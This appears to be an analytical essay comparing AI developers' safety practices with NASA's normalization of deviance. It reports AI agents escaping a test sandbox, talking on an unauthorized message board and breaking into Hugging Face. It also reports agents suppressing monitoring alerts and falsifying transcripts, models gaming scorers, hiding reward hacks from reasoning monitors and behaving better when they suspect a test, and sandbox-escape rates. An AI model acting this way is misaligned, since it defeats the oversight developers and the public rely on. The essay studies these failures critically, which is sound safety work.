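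The February 2026 revision loosened Anthropic's policy the most. Until then, the company had promised to hold back a model if the required safeguards were not ready. Under the new version, it would delay development if it both considered itself the leader in AI and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. Anthropic argued that if one careful company paused, less careful ones would be ahead, that governments had not acted, and that the thresholds had proved hard to apply. It also promised to publish regular risk reports, with outside review in some circumstances.

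A promise to stop matters only when stopping would require a sacrifice, and Anthropic dropped its promise as its models approached the levels at which it might have applied. Readers who never believed the promise may still think the new version more honest. The timing is hard to interpret further because so much was happening at once. Anthropic had closed its funding round twelve days earlier, and its chief executive met the US defense secretary about the Pentagon dispute on the day the new policy came out. The company's own explanation, which is largely about competition, is better evidence than these coincidences.

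### Clauses about competitors

All three companies' frameworks say that their safeguards may depend on what competitors do. Anthropic's first version, in 2023, allowed substantial loosening only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent. Under the broader clause in its October 2024 version, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer reached a dangerous capability without equivalent ones, though it would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. OpenAI added its clause two months later, saying it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge that it was making an adjustment, and keep its safeguards more protective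 than its rival's.

The argument for such clauses is that if anyone can get the same dangerous help from another company's model, a careful developer that keeps its safeguard loses customers and does little to protect the public. This argument is reasonable for a single capability that is already widely available.

Each company's standard now depends partly on the others', so standards could fall step by step. If one developer drops a safeguard, a second that has promised only to remain more protective than the first can drop most of its own. A third can then cite both to justify weakening its own. No single step adds much risk compared with the step before. OpenAI's promise to announce any adjustment would at least make such a sequence visible.

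The spread of these clauses matches what Barkett and colleagues predict for normalization. The clauses might also reflect a kind of learning, since the companies may have found that they cannot keep promises their rivals have not made. But that knowledge is about the market and does not show whether the models are safe.

Some changes in practice also don't appear in the written rules. In *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, Jones (2026) reported in September that Anthropic had for the first time released a model without giving it to the British government's testing body. The omission came about a month after the Institute published a report on troubling behavior by an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5. But the Institute later tested an early version of Mythos 5.2, so the omission did not become regular practice.

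The companies have weakened several promises to stop or hold back while expanding what they test, monitor and report. This looks more like Rasmussen's pressure toward the boundary than Vaughan's normalization. The booster engineers came to believe that O-ring erosion was safe, whereas Anthropic still described AI as very dangerous when it gave up its promise to pause. Warning the company about the danger would therefore do little to reverse the change, because it already accepts that the danger is real but thinks it would lose too much by acting alone.

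### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking ability escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI had intended the agents to work separately and without internet access. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, describes how about 1,200 of them communicated on an unauthorized message board. About 700 took part in the attack. METR found that the agents were mainly trying to find out how an automated scorer would grade them. Many had been given tasks that were unintentionally impossible to complete honestly.

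OpenAI had several warnings. On 8 May, an agent that could not open the files for an ordinary spreadsheet task tried and failed to reach the internet through a shared internal service. Four days later, another agent used the service to leave a note asking other agents for a missing file. By 26 May, some agents had reached the internet without permission. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team saw signs in late May that agents were using the service as a message board and accessing the internet without permission.

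On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to a hacking evaluation and found that agents were using the shared service as a message board, but on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. The agents were so active that the service failed on 4 July. The next day responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, staff took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the weaknesses they knew about. Hacking evaluations resumed on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet the next day, and by 11 July they were inside Hugging Face's systems.

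So staff treated the June alert as a by-product of a test, and the July outage as a security problem they could repair. Both descriptions were accurate, but neither led anyone to ask why the agents kept looking for ways out. NASA had similarly classed the foam strike on Columbia as a maintenance problem to deal with after landing. OpenAI has not explained why its staff saw no need to stop in June. One plausible reason is that they were testing the agents' hacking, so hacking did not look like an anomaly to them.

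This incident is stronger evidence of structural secrecy than anything in Barkett and colleagues' paper. One team had noticed the message board in May, and responders had found it again in June, but this knowledge was in different parts of the company. The leaders who handled the July outage did not know that the board existed or how much it mattered.

The incident is less convincing as an example of normalization. NASA flew for years with a joint it had not fixed, while the warnings at OpenAI spanned about two months and staff made real repairs before restarting. Only two decisions to continue are known, on 27 June and 7 July, which is too few to show that OpenAI was gradually loosening its limits. They are better evidence of weak correction, in which people fix the immediate fault and restart before they understand its cause.

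The account of those decisions also comes almost entirely from OpenAI. METR's investigators, including one from Redwood Research, spent six days at the company and concentrated on the week of the attack. Their review did not cover the earlier incidents in training, OpenAI's own investigation or its planned remedies. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, though METR said the report noted every removal that mattered to their conclusions. METR's findings are therefore good evidence of what the agents did, but they cannot confirm how staff handled the warnings.

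The tests were a safety measure that helped create the danger, as the leak check had on the shuttle's boosters. OpenAI ran the agents with reduced safeguards to learn the most they could do, so that it could decide what protection the released models should have. It later found that agents were more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and software that customers' models use. OpenAI also had monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehavior, but it did not use them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be somewhat generous, because the investigation had taught OpenAI what to look for.

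### What changed after the break-in

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on the newest models it meant to release and put its largest planned training run on hold. It isolated its test environments more thoroughly. It also began to require monitoring of a model's reasoning whenever a model as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, uses tools in training or tests. It started writing clearer rules about who can stop a test and who can approve restarting it.

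The most significant change is that responders must now justify continuing an activity after a monitor raises one of the most severe alerts. They have 30 minutes to establish that the alert is false, and if they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. In June, staff had let a test continue because they saw no need to stop it. The new rule will be hardest to keep if false alarms become frequent, because every pause delays research and staff will be tempted to reclassify the alerts.

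The break-in also exposed a gap in safety frameworks. According to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, safety experts thought it showed that OpenAI's models had reached the "critical" level for cybersecurity. OpenAI's 2025 framework requires safeguards during development for models at that level, but its rules for the level below focus on release. The main model in the attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so pre-release tests would have come too late.

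California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that the company knowingly developed advanced models without necessary safeguards and misled the public about their safety. Bonta also cites OpenAI's report, in early October, that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. The suit asks a court to order changes in the company's practices and make it give up profits from the risky ones. The state calls the Hugging Face hack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

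No court has yet decided these allegations. The disagreement resembles the old dispute about Challenger, since Bonta describes people who knew of a danger and went ahead, while OpenAI describes early signals whose meaning became clear only afterwards. The events of May and June make some kind of escape look foreseeable, but they are weaker evidence that anyone at OpenAI foresaw an attack on another company. The claim that OpenAI acted "knowingly" depends on such evidence.

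OpenAI is right that it is not the only company with this problem. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns tests in which the UK AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the test that affected real people and organizations. The Institute had deliberately allowed internet access, as it normally did at the time, and has since changed that practice. But a problem is not acceptable just because every company shares it. If all of them work in the same way, outsiders have no stricter example to compare them with.

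### What a clean evaluation proves

Safety frameworks depend on tests, and a test is less informative if the model can tell that it is being tested, because it might behave well only for that reason. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening. In 96 percent of cases in the Institute's tests, an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered the possibility that it was in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

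The formula used earlier for shuttle flights shows how much this could matter. Suppose a model behaves well in all of 1,000 test runs. If every run counts as evidence, the 95 percent upper bound on its rate of bad behavior is about 0.3 percent. But suppose the model suspected a test in 960 of the runs and would have behaved well in those whatever its real tendencies. Then only the other 40 runs are evidence of how it acts when it suspects nothing, and the upper bound on its rate of bad behavior in that situation is about 7 percent.

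This is close to the worst case, because a model can consider that it is being tested and still act as it otherwise would. A narrower measure counts only cases in which suspicion seems to have affected a choice. Anthropic looked for signs of this in its models' internal workings during its own behavioral tests, and found them in 43 percent of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36 percent for Claude Opus 5.5. If 43 percent of the 1,000 runs in the example were uninformative, the upper bound would be only about 0.5 percent.

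Narrowing the range of 0.5 to 7 percent would require knowing how much a model's behavior changes when it suspects it is being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) complains that Anthropic published how often Mythos 5.2 was aware of a test but hardly anything about how much, or in which direction, that awareness changed its behavior.

Experiments suggest that models usually appear safer when they recognize that they are being tested. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reports that covert harmful behavior became more common when researchers removed a model's awareness of being tested, and less common when they added it. This is stronger evidence than a count of how often models remark that they might be in a test, because the researchers changed the awareness directly. Apollo Research (2026), a company that tests models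 for deception, adds that the problem may become harder to detect, since more capable models will probably be better at hiding their suspicion. A model could also do badly on purpose if it recognizes a test of dangerous capabilities.

Bad behavior in a test remains strong evidence, just as one failed flight reveals more about a rocket than many successful ones. Developers could still explain it away by saying that the model believed nobody real would be hurt. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined that excuse by recreating the British test. Mythos 5 often argued that its targets were simulated, but its arguments were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that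 testers count such behavior as important evidence of failure even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This would keep developers from using the excuse to normalize bad test results.

Test awareness can also lower a safety standard without anyone revising it. If a framework requires models to pass a test, and each new model is better at recognizing that test, passing becomes weaker evidence of safety with each model. Comparing successive frameworks would not reveal the change, because the written rule stays the same.

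### Where the comparison with NASA breaks down

AI companies argue about catastrophic risk much more openly than NASA did. They employ large safety teams, and some of their leaders warn the public about the technology they are building. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge this difference but doubt that awareness is enough if the pressures stay the same. The O-ring case partly supports them, because engineers at NASA and Thiokol discussed the erosion for years, although they did so inside one program. When Anthropic weakened its promise to pause, outsiders could read the old and new versions and object within hours. Public criticism makes it harder to loosen a rule unnoticed, even if it does not stop a company that is willing to take it.

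AI models also change much faster than the shuttle did. The shuttle's joint stayed basically the same for 24 flights, so each safe return seemed to be evidence that the next launch would be safe. An AI developer may replace its best model several times a year, and the new one may have abilities the old one lacked. People have less time to get used to any one anomaly, which should slow normalization. They also have less reason to rely on the safety record, since the safe use of an old model is weak evidence about a more capable one. Developers may rely on it anyway if they see it as the company's record instead of the model's.

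Barkett and colleagues add that failures in AI are harder to see. An inspector could measure how much of an O-ring had burned away, but there is no agreed way to measure how far a model departs from its developers' intentions. The evidence about AI is richer in one respect, because METR had about 1,300 transcripts in which agents wrote out their reasoning as they acted. But there was too much text for three people to read, so they relied heavily on AI tools that were often unreliable. Agents had also falsified small parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts that METR evaluated.

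The most basic difference is that AI has no agreed standard to deviate from. The first eroded O-ring plainly departed from NASA's design, but nobody has established how often a model may ignore an instruction or how well a test environment must contain it. So whatever the leading companies do can become normal without ever having counted as deviant. The nearest substitute is what each company wrote down before it knew how its next model would behave. OpenAI had decided in advance that its test agents should not reach the internet or communicate with one another, so their behavior in May 2026 was an anomaly by the company's own rules, two months before anyone outside the company was harmed.

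## Whether users of AI agents relax their checks

As people gain experience with AI agents, they let the agents do more without asking for approval. Some of this is a sensible response to better models, and some comes from having too much to review. There is also good evidence that people's attention fades as they approve one request after another, but the published data do not show how much of the long-term change is due to complacency.

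### A warning from security researchers

The security researcher Johann Rehberger applied Vaughan's term to AI companies in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, an essay that the software developer Simon Willison (2025) quoted at length that December. Rehberger argues that language models do not follow instructions consistently, yet companies increasingly let the models' output trigger actions with real consequences. He says that because this usually goes well, companies become less careful or skip human oversight "because 'it worked last time,'" and come to mistake the absence of a successful attack for good security.

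Rehberger worries mainly about *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an AI model will read, such as a web page or an email, so that the model obeys the attacker instead of its user. With attackers involved, a record without incidents is even weaker evidence of safety than it was at NASA. The physics affecting O-rings in cold weather stayed the same from launch to launch, but criminals may ignore a weakness until enough people have given agents access to their email and bank accounts.

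Willison asked whether anyone would care about prompt injection before it caused a headline-grabbing economic loss. The near-miss experiments suggest this worry is reasonable, since people were often reassured when a disaster did not happen.

Willison's own habits changed too. *Faulty Towers, vibe sickness, and the vibe bobsled* reports that his rule for serious projects was never to commit AI-written code he could not explain to somebody else. About a year later, he wrote that coding agents had become more reliable and that he no longer reviewed every line of their code, "even for my production level stuff."

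### How often users let agents act unasked

The largest body of data comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which until August 2026 asked users by default to approve commands and changes to files. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions turned off all approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, and that users with 750 sessions did so in over 40 percent.

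Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for users with around ten sessions. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.) Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee the agent but have switched from approving each step to intervening when something goes wrong.

That is plausible, but interruptions are a poor measure of vigilance. Users who must approve each action can stop the agent by refusing one, so they have less need to interrupt. Switching to automatic approval could therefore raise the number of interruptions even if the user paid less attention. When Anthropic had Claude classify 500,000 interruptions, only 32 percent were to supply missing technical context or corrections. Another 17 percent came from users who found the agent slow, stuck or excessive. The comparison is also between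 different people, and those who stay for 750 sessions may have been more trusting from the start.

By August 2026, users were approving 97 percent of Claude Code's permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Careful users would also approve nearly every request if nearly every command were safe, so this figure alone does not show carelessness. Users rejected 39 percent of the agent's proposed plans, so they did not approve everything by reflex. But people may reject a plan because they want something different rather than because it is dangerous.

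Users' settings are better evidence of drift. By June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without a request for approval, and the share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Many of these rules were much broader than they looked. A rule that allows any Python program, for example, allows almost anything, because a Python program can delete files or send them elsewhere. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) argues more generally that "always allow" choices reduce fatigue but silently widen what the user trusts. A user who writes such a rule to avoid one tedious request may never look at it again.

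For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115 about these habits. In the survey, 33.6 percent said they had become less careful about permission requests over time, and 31.8 percent said they watched an agent less closely after it had performed reliably. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first but found the requests were all similar: "So after that, I stopped caring." Another described having three hours to deliver something and reading none of the code.

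The same survey also contains evidence of good judgment. About 77 percent of respondents said they looked more carefully at requests to write or delete files or to gain extra privileges, and 70 percent said they watched more closely when the work was important or risky. These are self-reports, and people probably overstate how careful they are.

### How companies review AI-written code

Code review is another check on an agent's work, besides approval of its actions. Programmers usually submit a change as a *pull request*, which colleagues can examine before it becomes part of the shared code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at one software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within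 a year.

The company reached the goal in the tenth month, but human review did not keep up. The table shows how it changed.

| Measure | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The number of pull requests roughly tripled while the number of reviewers grew by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. This looks more like production pressure than misplaced trust in AI, since reviewers seem to have been short of time for all changes, whether or not AI wrote them. When He and colleagues compared changes by the same author in the same month, those labelled as AI-written were about as likely as others to get a human review and drew slightly more comments.

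The company did not have to undo a larger share of its changes afterwards, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality. It is weaker evidence that the lost reviews were unnecessary, because a rare security flaw can stay in a program for years before anyone finds it. The loss of this layer of defence could therefore go unnoticed, as Rasmussen would expect.

*Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?* (Awan, 2026) tested whether developers become complacent when they work with agents, and did not find that they do. The study followed 669 developers in 103 code repositories before and after agents began contributing. Reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive, but the same thing happened among 228 developers in repositories without agents, so Awan attributes the change to wider trends in software development. Developers who worked with agents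 also tested their code somewhat more and wrote 77 percent longer descriptions of their changes.

Without the comparison group, the decline in reviewing would have looked like an effect of the agents. The comparison is imperfect, though, because developers in a repository without agents may still use AI to help write or review code, so AI could be contributing to the wider trend. The longer descriptions may not reflect extra effort, since an agent can write them.

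Many companies have not decided what counts as a proper review of AI-written code. Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, reports on a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, sponsored by a company that sells AI code review. About 47 percent said their organizations relied on agents to review code that the same agents had written. Only 14 percent said their organizations had clear, consistently applied standards for reviewing AI-written code. Without such standards, a company can hardly tell whether its reviews have slipped.

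### Better models, better supervision or complacency

Psychologists use the term *automation complacency* for people's tendency to monitor a reliable machine less closely than the remaining risk warrants. In experiments that Raja Parasuraman and colleagues published in 1993, people who supervised an automated system while doing other tasks missed more of its failures when it had been consistently reliable than when its reliability had varied. In a related effect, *habituation*, people stop noticing a warning they have seen many times.

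Users may check an agent less because they have become complacent, because the agent has become safer, or because they have learned which actions deserve attention. To separate these explanations, researchers could plant the same mistakes in the work of one unchanging model and follow the same users for months. Over time, complacent users would catch fewer of the dangerous mistakes, while skilled users would catch more, even if they also approved more of the harmless actions. Researchers could then upgrade the model to see how much users relax when it performs better.

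An experiment that Anthropic commissioned comes closest to testing whether users relax their checks. A research vendor paid 1,053 professional testers to work on coding tasks with an agent. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused to approve it. Testers caught about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

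This decline is strong evidence that attention fades during a session, though the cause may be fatigue rather than the slow growth of trust over months. Better models cannot explain it, because the planted commands were dangerous whenever they appeared, and neither can better supervision, because a skilled supervisor would have stopped them. The testers had little at stake because they were not working on their own projects. Anthropic was also about to replace manual approval with an automated check, so it had an interest in showing that manual approval worked badly.

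The testers missed most of the dangerous commands even at the start, so their vigilance had little room to decline. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) also found approval to be a weak safeguard. In that study, 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions, some of which went beyond what the user had asked for. According to Salerno and colleagues, a human explicitly approved most of the actions that overstepped.

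The harm from relaxed checking therefore depends on how good the checking was to begin with. If a user goes from catching 17 percent of dangerous commands to catching 5 percent, the share that gets through rises from 83 to 95 percent. A model that attempted 13 percent fewer dangerous commands would offset that increase. But if a careful reviewer's catch rate fell from 80 to 5 percent, the share getting through would rise from 20 to 95 percent, and the model would have to attempt about 79 percent fewer. Both calculations assume that the agent does the same amount of work, but people who trust an agent usually give it more to do.

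Records of mishaps cannot settle the question. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems involving agents and users' files, and found that weak user review had contributed to 105. In 80 cases, the user had let the agent act without asking first. These figures leave out users who did the same and lost nothing, a flaw Perrow also saw in accident studies.

### Whether incidents changed practice

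Anthropic changed its practices in response to its own agents' mistakes. Its *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an internal log of times when agents did more than their users intended. One agent misread an instruction and deleted branches of shared code. Another uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and a third tried to alter a live database.

Anthropic used such cases to design auto mode, an automated check in which a second AI model reviews risky actions before they happen. The company tested the check on 52 real actions that an employee had refused or that someone had flagged afterwards, and it missed 17 percent of them. Anthropic treated these near misses as signs of danger and used them to test its defences instead of normalizing them.

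In August 2026, however, Anthropic began making auto mode the default, so most users would no longer approve each action. The company had asked whether the automated check was at least as safe as "an average user clicking through prompts." That comparison used users' relaxed habits as the standard, much as NASA compared new foam strikes with old ones rather than with the specification. In its earlier article, Anthropic had said auto mode was arguably a step backward for anyone who reviewed every action carefully.

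The change is still defensible. In the experiment with paid testers, auto mode blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands that people had mostly approved, and its performance did not decline during a session. NASA had no such evidence that the foam was safe. Anthropic also still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems. The new risk is that users will have little reason to notice if the automated check gets worse, so someone has to keep testing it with planted dangerous commands.

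Rehberger's argument implies that relaxed habits will eventually lead to a serious failure. The Hugging Face break-in was a serious public failure of AI agents, but it arose from a developer's tests, not from users approving requests without reading them, and it did not involve prompt injection. As of early December 2026, no prompt-injection attack appears to have caused the kind of economic loss Willison had in mind.

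One reason may be that some agents have become much harder to hijack. Anthropic commissioned a test from Trajectory Labs that tried 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. None of the attempts succeeded against three Claude models running in auto mode, while 5.8 percent succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with its own automated review. OpenAI released a new version of that review soon afterwards.

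If the 720 attempts on each Claude model were independent, the 95 percent upper bound on the success rate would be about 0.4 percent. If repeating a scenario revealed nothing new, only 72 attempts would count, and the bound would be about 4 percent. The attacks had also been optimized against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, whereas a determined attacker could optimize against the current one.

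## Whether learning algorithms drift in the same way

A reinforcement learner can move toward a safety boundary for one of the same reasons an organization does. Reducing the safety margin raises the learner's score immediately, while the resulting harm may be too rare to appear during training. This resembles Rasmussen's drift more than Vaughan's normalization, because a training algorithm cannot reinterpret a danger signal as Vaughan's working groups did.

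### The parts compared

A reinforcement learner repeatedly attempts a task, and each attempt is called an *episode*. It follows a *policy*, a rule for choosing what to do in each situation, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy after each batch of episodes. Developers decide what earns or loses points.

| Part of the process | In an organization | In a reinforcement learner |
|---|---|---|
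| Success as feedback | A safe flight counts in favor of the current practice | High scores make the actions behind them more likely |
| Pressure | Managers want savings and workers want less effort | The score rewards speed or output |
| Treatment of anomalies | People see a warning sign and come to accept it | An event that does not change the score has no effect |
| Correction | Inspections, near-miss reports and accidents, often too weak | Only the penalties that occur during training |

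Learning algorithms most resemble drifting organizations in how they respond to success and pressure. In both, a practice that saves time and causes no visible harm becomes more common, and the pressure to save time continues after each saving.

Organizations and learning algorithms differ most in how they treat anomalies. The shuttle engineers knew that O-ring erosion departed from the design, and they reasoned that it was acceptable. If a robot's score does not count scrapes against a wall, those scrapes do not change its policy, whether there is one or a thousand.

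Language models complicate the comparison because they can write out reasons for what they do. Claude Mythos 5's excuse that its hacking targets were simulated, which Järviniemi and colleagues examined, resembles how an engineer explains away a warning. But normalization also requires the excuse to become a standard for later cases. Training could have a similar effect by making an excuse more likely whenever a high score followed it. Even then, the algorithm would reinforce the excuse because of the score, without assessing whether it was true.

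Engineers and learning algorithms each have advantages in correcting drift. An engineer can warn of a failure nobody has seen, whereas an algorithm that learns only from scores can't learn to avoid that failure until it happens in training. But arguments from a manager under schedule pressure don't change how the algorithm responds to a penalty. A simulated robot can also train for millions of episodes, far more than the number of missions any spacecraft could fly.

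### A worked example

Suppose a learner controls a warehouse robot that can drive either well away from a ledge or close to it. The closer route is faster and earns 1 more point per episode, but it adds a 1-in-10,000 chance of a fall that costs 100,000 points. The average effect of choosing the smaller margin is:

1 − (100,000 / 10,000) = −9 points per episode

The robot should therefore stay away from the ledge. But it has about a 90 percent chance (0.9999^1,000) of driving close to the ledge for 1,000 episodes without falling. In those runs, driving close finishes 1,000 points ahead, so training favors it. In the remaining runs, it finishes at least 99,000 points behind. The average over many runs correctly shows that staying away is better, but most single runs suggest the opposite, as they did for the people who underweighted rare events after learning about a gamble from experience.

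Longer training helps because the robot is more likely to experience a fall. The chance of having seen no fall is 37 percent after 10,000 episodes close to the ledge, and 5 percent after 30,000. This works only if the robot can fall in the simulation. If the programmers left out the ledge, training will favor the faster route however long it runs.

The way developers calculate the score also matters. Suppose they cap any loss at 1,000 points so that one extreme episode does not disrupt training. Driving close to the ledge then gains an average of 0.9 points per episode (1 − 0.1). More training will make the robot take this unsafe route more reliably, because the score no longer reflects how bad a fall is.

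So far the robot has cut its margin only once. For something more like drift, suppose it can move toward the ledge in ten steps. Each step earns another point and adds 1 in 10,000 to the chance of a fall in each episode, and the robot takes a new step after every 1,000 episodes without a fall. About 55 percent of runs would get through three steps and 37 percent would get through four, but only 0.4 percent would get through all ten. Most runs would show a few small steps, each supported by a record with no falls, and then a fall. In a simulation, the learner can correct its policy after a fall without real damage, but if training stops after the third step, the first fall may happen in a real warehouse.

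### What would make the learner keep its margin

Developers can penalize a precursor, an event that comes before the disaster and happens more often, much as an organization can take near misses seriously. Suppose the robot's wheel slips over the edge in one of every 100 episodes on the closer route, and one slip in 100 ends in a fall. A penalty of 1,000 points per slip equals the average damage a slip causes. In a run of 1,000 episodes on that route, the robot would slip about ten times, and the closer route would score worse in all but about one run in 2,000.

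A second option is to simulate failures more often than they occur naturally. If the simulation makes falls 100 times as common and divides the penalty by 100, the average effect is still −9 points, but the learner is much more likely to encounter the danger. If the developers forget to reduce the penalty, the average effect becomes −999 points, and the robot will give up useful shortcuts that carry very little risk. Both this method and a penalty on precursors require someone to know in advance how the system might fail.

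Developers can also impose a fixed constraint, such as software that stops the robot from going within a meter of the ledge, whatever the score. The constraint works even if training never includes a fall. But the robot still scores higher the closer it gets, so it will probably learn to drive exactly a meter away. That meter is then the whole safety margin, and it has to allow for problems such as a slippery floor or a faulty sensor.

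### The hot stove effect

Learning from experience can also make a learner too cautious. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as information restriction*, named this the *hot stove effect* after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on a hot one again, or on a cold one.

Denrell and March showed that the habit of repeating successful actions can make an organization reluctant to take risks, a reluctance people usually attribute to its character or culture. An option that turns out badly at first looks worse than it is, so the learner stops choosing it and never gets the evidence that would correct the mistake. The learner does eventually correct overestimates, because it keeps choosing options that turned out well at first, including any that may have looked better than they are.

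Suppose the robot's true chance of falling on the closer route is 1 in a million, so that the route gains 0.9 points per episode on average. A robot that happens to fall early is 100,000 points behind. It would need about 100,000 more episodes on that route without a fall to make up the loss, but it never gets them because it now avoids the route.

A learner can become biased against an option without avoiding it completely. Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* extended the theory to learners that choose an option less often when they rate it as inferior. These learners can still correct an estimate that is too low, but they collect the evidence more slowly. Developers can reduce the bias by making the learner try unpopular options at random, which is safe in a simulation but may not be in the real world.

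The hot stove effect limits how far drift can go, but usually only after a loss. In the original example, where the chance of a fall is 1 in 10,000, the learner is still too bold after 1,000 episodes in about 90 percent of runs because it has not yet fallen. The theory predicts that these learners will eventually correct their mistake, since they keep driving close to the ledge, but they have to fall first. Repeating what worked can therefore make a learner take too much risk before an accident and too little afterward.

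### A penalty that hid the warning sign

Penalizing a precursor can go wrong if it punishes a sign of bad behavior instead of the behavior itself. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on one of its models, includes an example from a small training run that was not part of any production model. The problem was *reward hacking*, in which a model earns a high score through a shortcut that defeats the purpose of the task, such as rigging a program's tests instead of fixing the program. A penalty for shortcuts had accidentally also applied to the model's written reasoning.

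The results, which Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, show that terms related to hacking became 61 percent less frequent in the model's reasoning, but signs of hacking in its solutions became 26 percent more common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 percent at the start of training to 36.4 percent at the end. A developer who looked only at the reasoning would have thought the model was hacking less.

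These percentages measure different things. Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and 126 at the end, in line with the 26 percent increase. The number it did not mention would have risen from about 11 to 46, while the number it mentioned would have fallen only from about 89 to 80. The 61 percent fall is therefore a better measure of the model's vocabulary than of how often it mentioned the shortcuts it took.

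Google also examined a comparable run in which it hid the model's thoughts. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which is fairly good evidence that pressure on the reasoning caused the decline. It does not show that this pressure caused the rise in hacking, since the ordinary reward for high scores could have done that. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the run as an example of why Google does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

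A company that punishes employees for reporting near misses can expect fewer reports too. But employees may stay silent because they fear punishment, while the algorithm can have the same effect just by making the penalized words less likely, even if the model never intended to hide anything.

The run is weak evidence of drift because the published figures compare only the start and end of training. They don't show whether the change came in a slow series of steps or suddenly. They also don't show the mechanism in the robot example, where cutting the margin seems beneficial because a rare disaster has not yet happened. Shortcuts in the run may instead have scored well every time.

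### Models that misbehave less than their predecessors

Results from Anthropic show that unwanted behavior can also become less common from one model to the next. Developers often run AI agents in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment that limits which files, tools and networks they can reach. *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox* (Faisal, 2026) reports on an escape test with more than 1,800 scenarios. Claude Mythos 5 used material from outside the sandbox in 39 percent of them, compared with 3.1 percent for Mythos 5.2.

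Anthropic designed a second test, Siren, to find out what models do when they can get out of a sandbox. It gave models routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes, with something outside that would help them finish (O’Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026, *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*). The test had 26 kinds of sandbox and more than 1,700 scenarios, none of which gave the model permission to leave. Anthropic counted a use of outside material as misaligned if no reasonable reading of the task allowed it.

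| Model | Share of scenarios with misaligned use |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 25.8% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 12.7% |
| Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 models | 0.6% to 1.6% |

The newest models still reached outside the boundary in 21 to 32 percent of scenarios, though they had mostly learned not to misuse what they found. Reaching outside could still be dangerous if it exposes private data or disrupts another system.

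Lack of ability probably does not explain the improvement, since Mythos 5.2 is better than Mythos 5.1 at finding security flaws. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) quotes a Mozilla engineer who said it had roughly doubled the earlier model's results. Anthropic does not fully know why its newer models did better. According to *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news report, its researchers think that training on boundaries, through both examples and reinforcement learning, may have helped.

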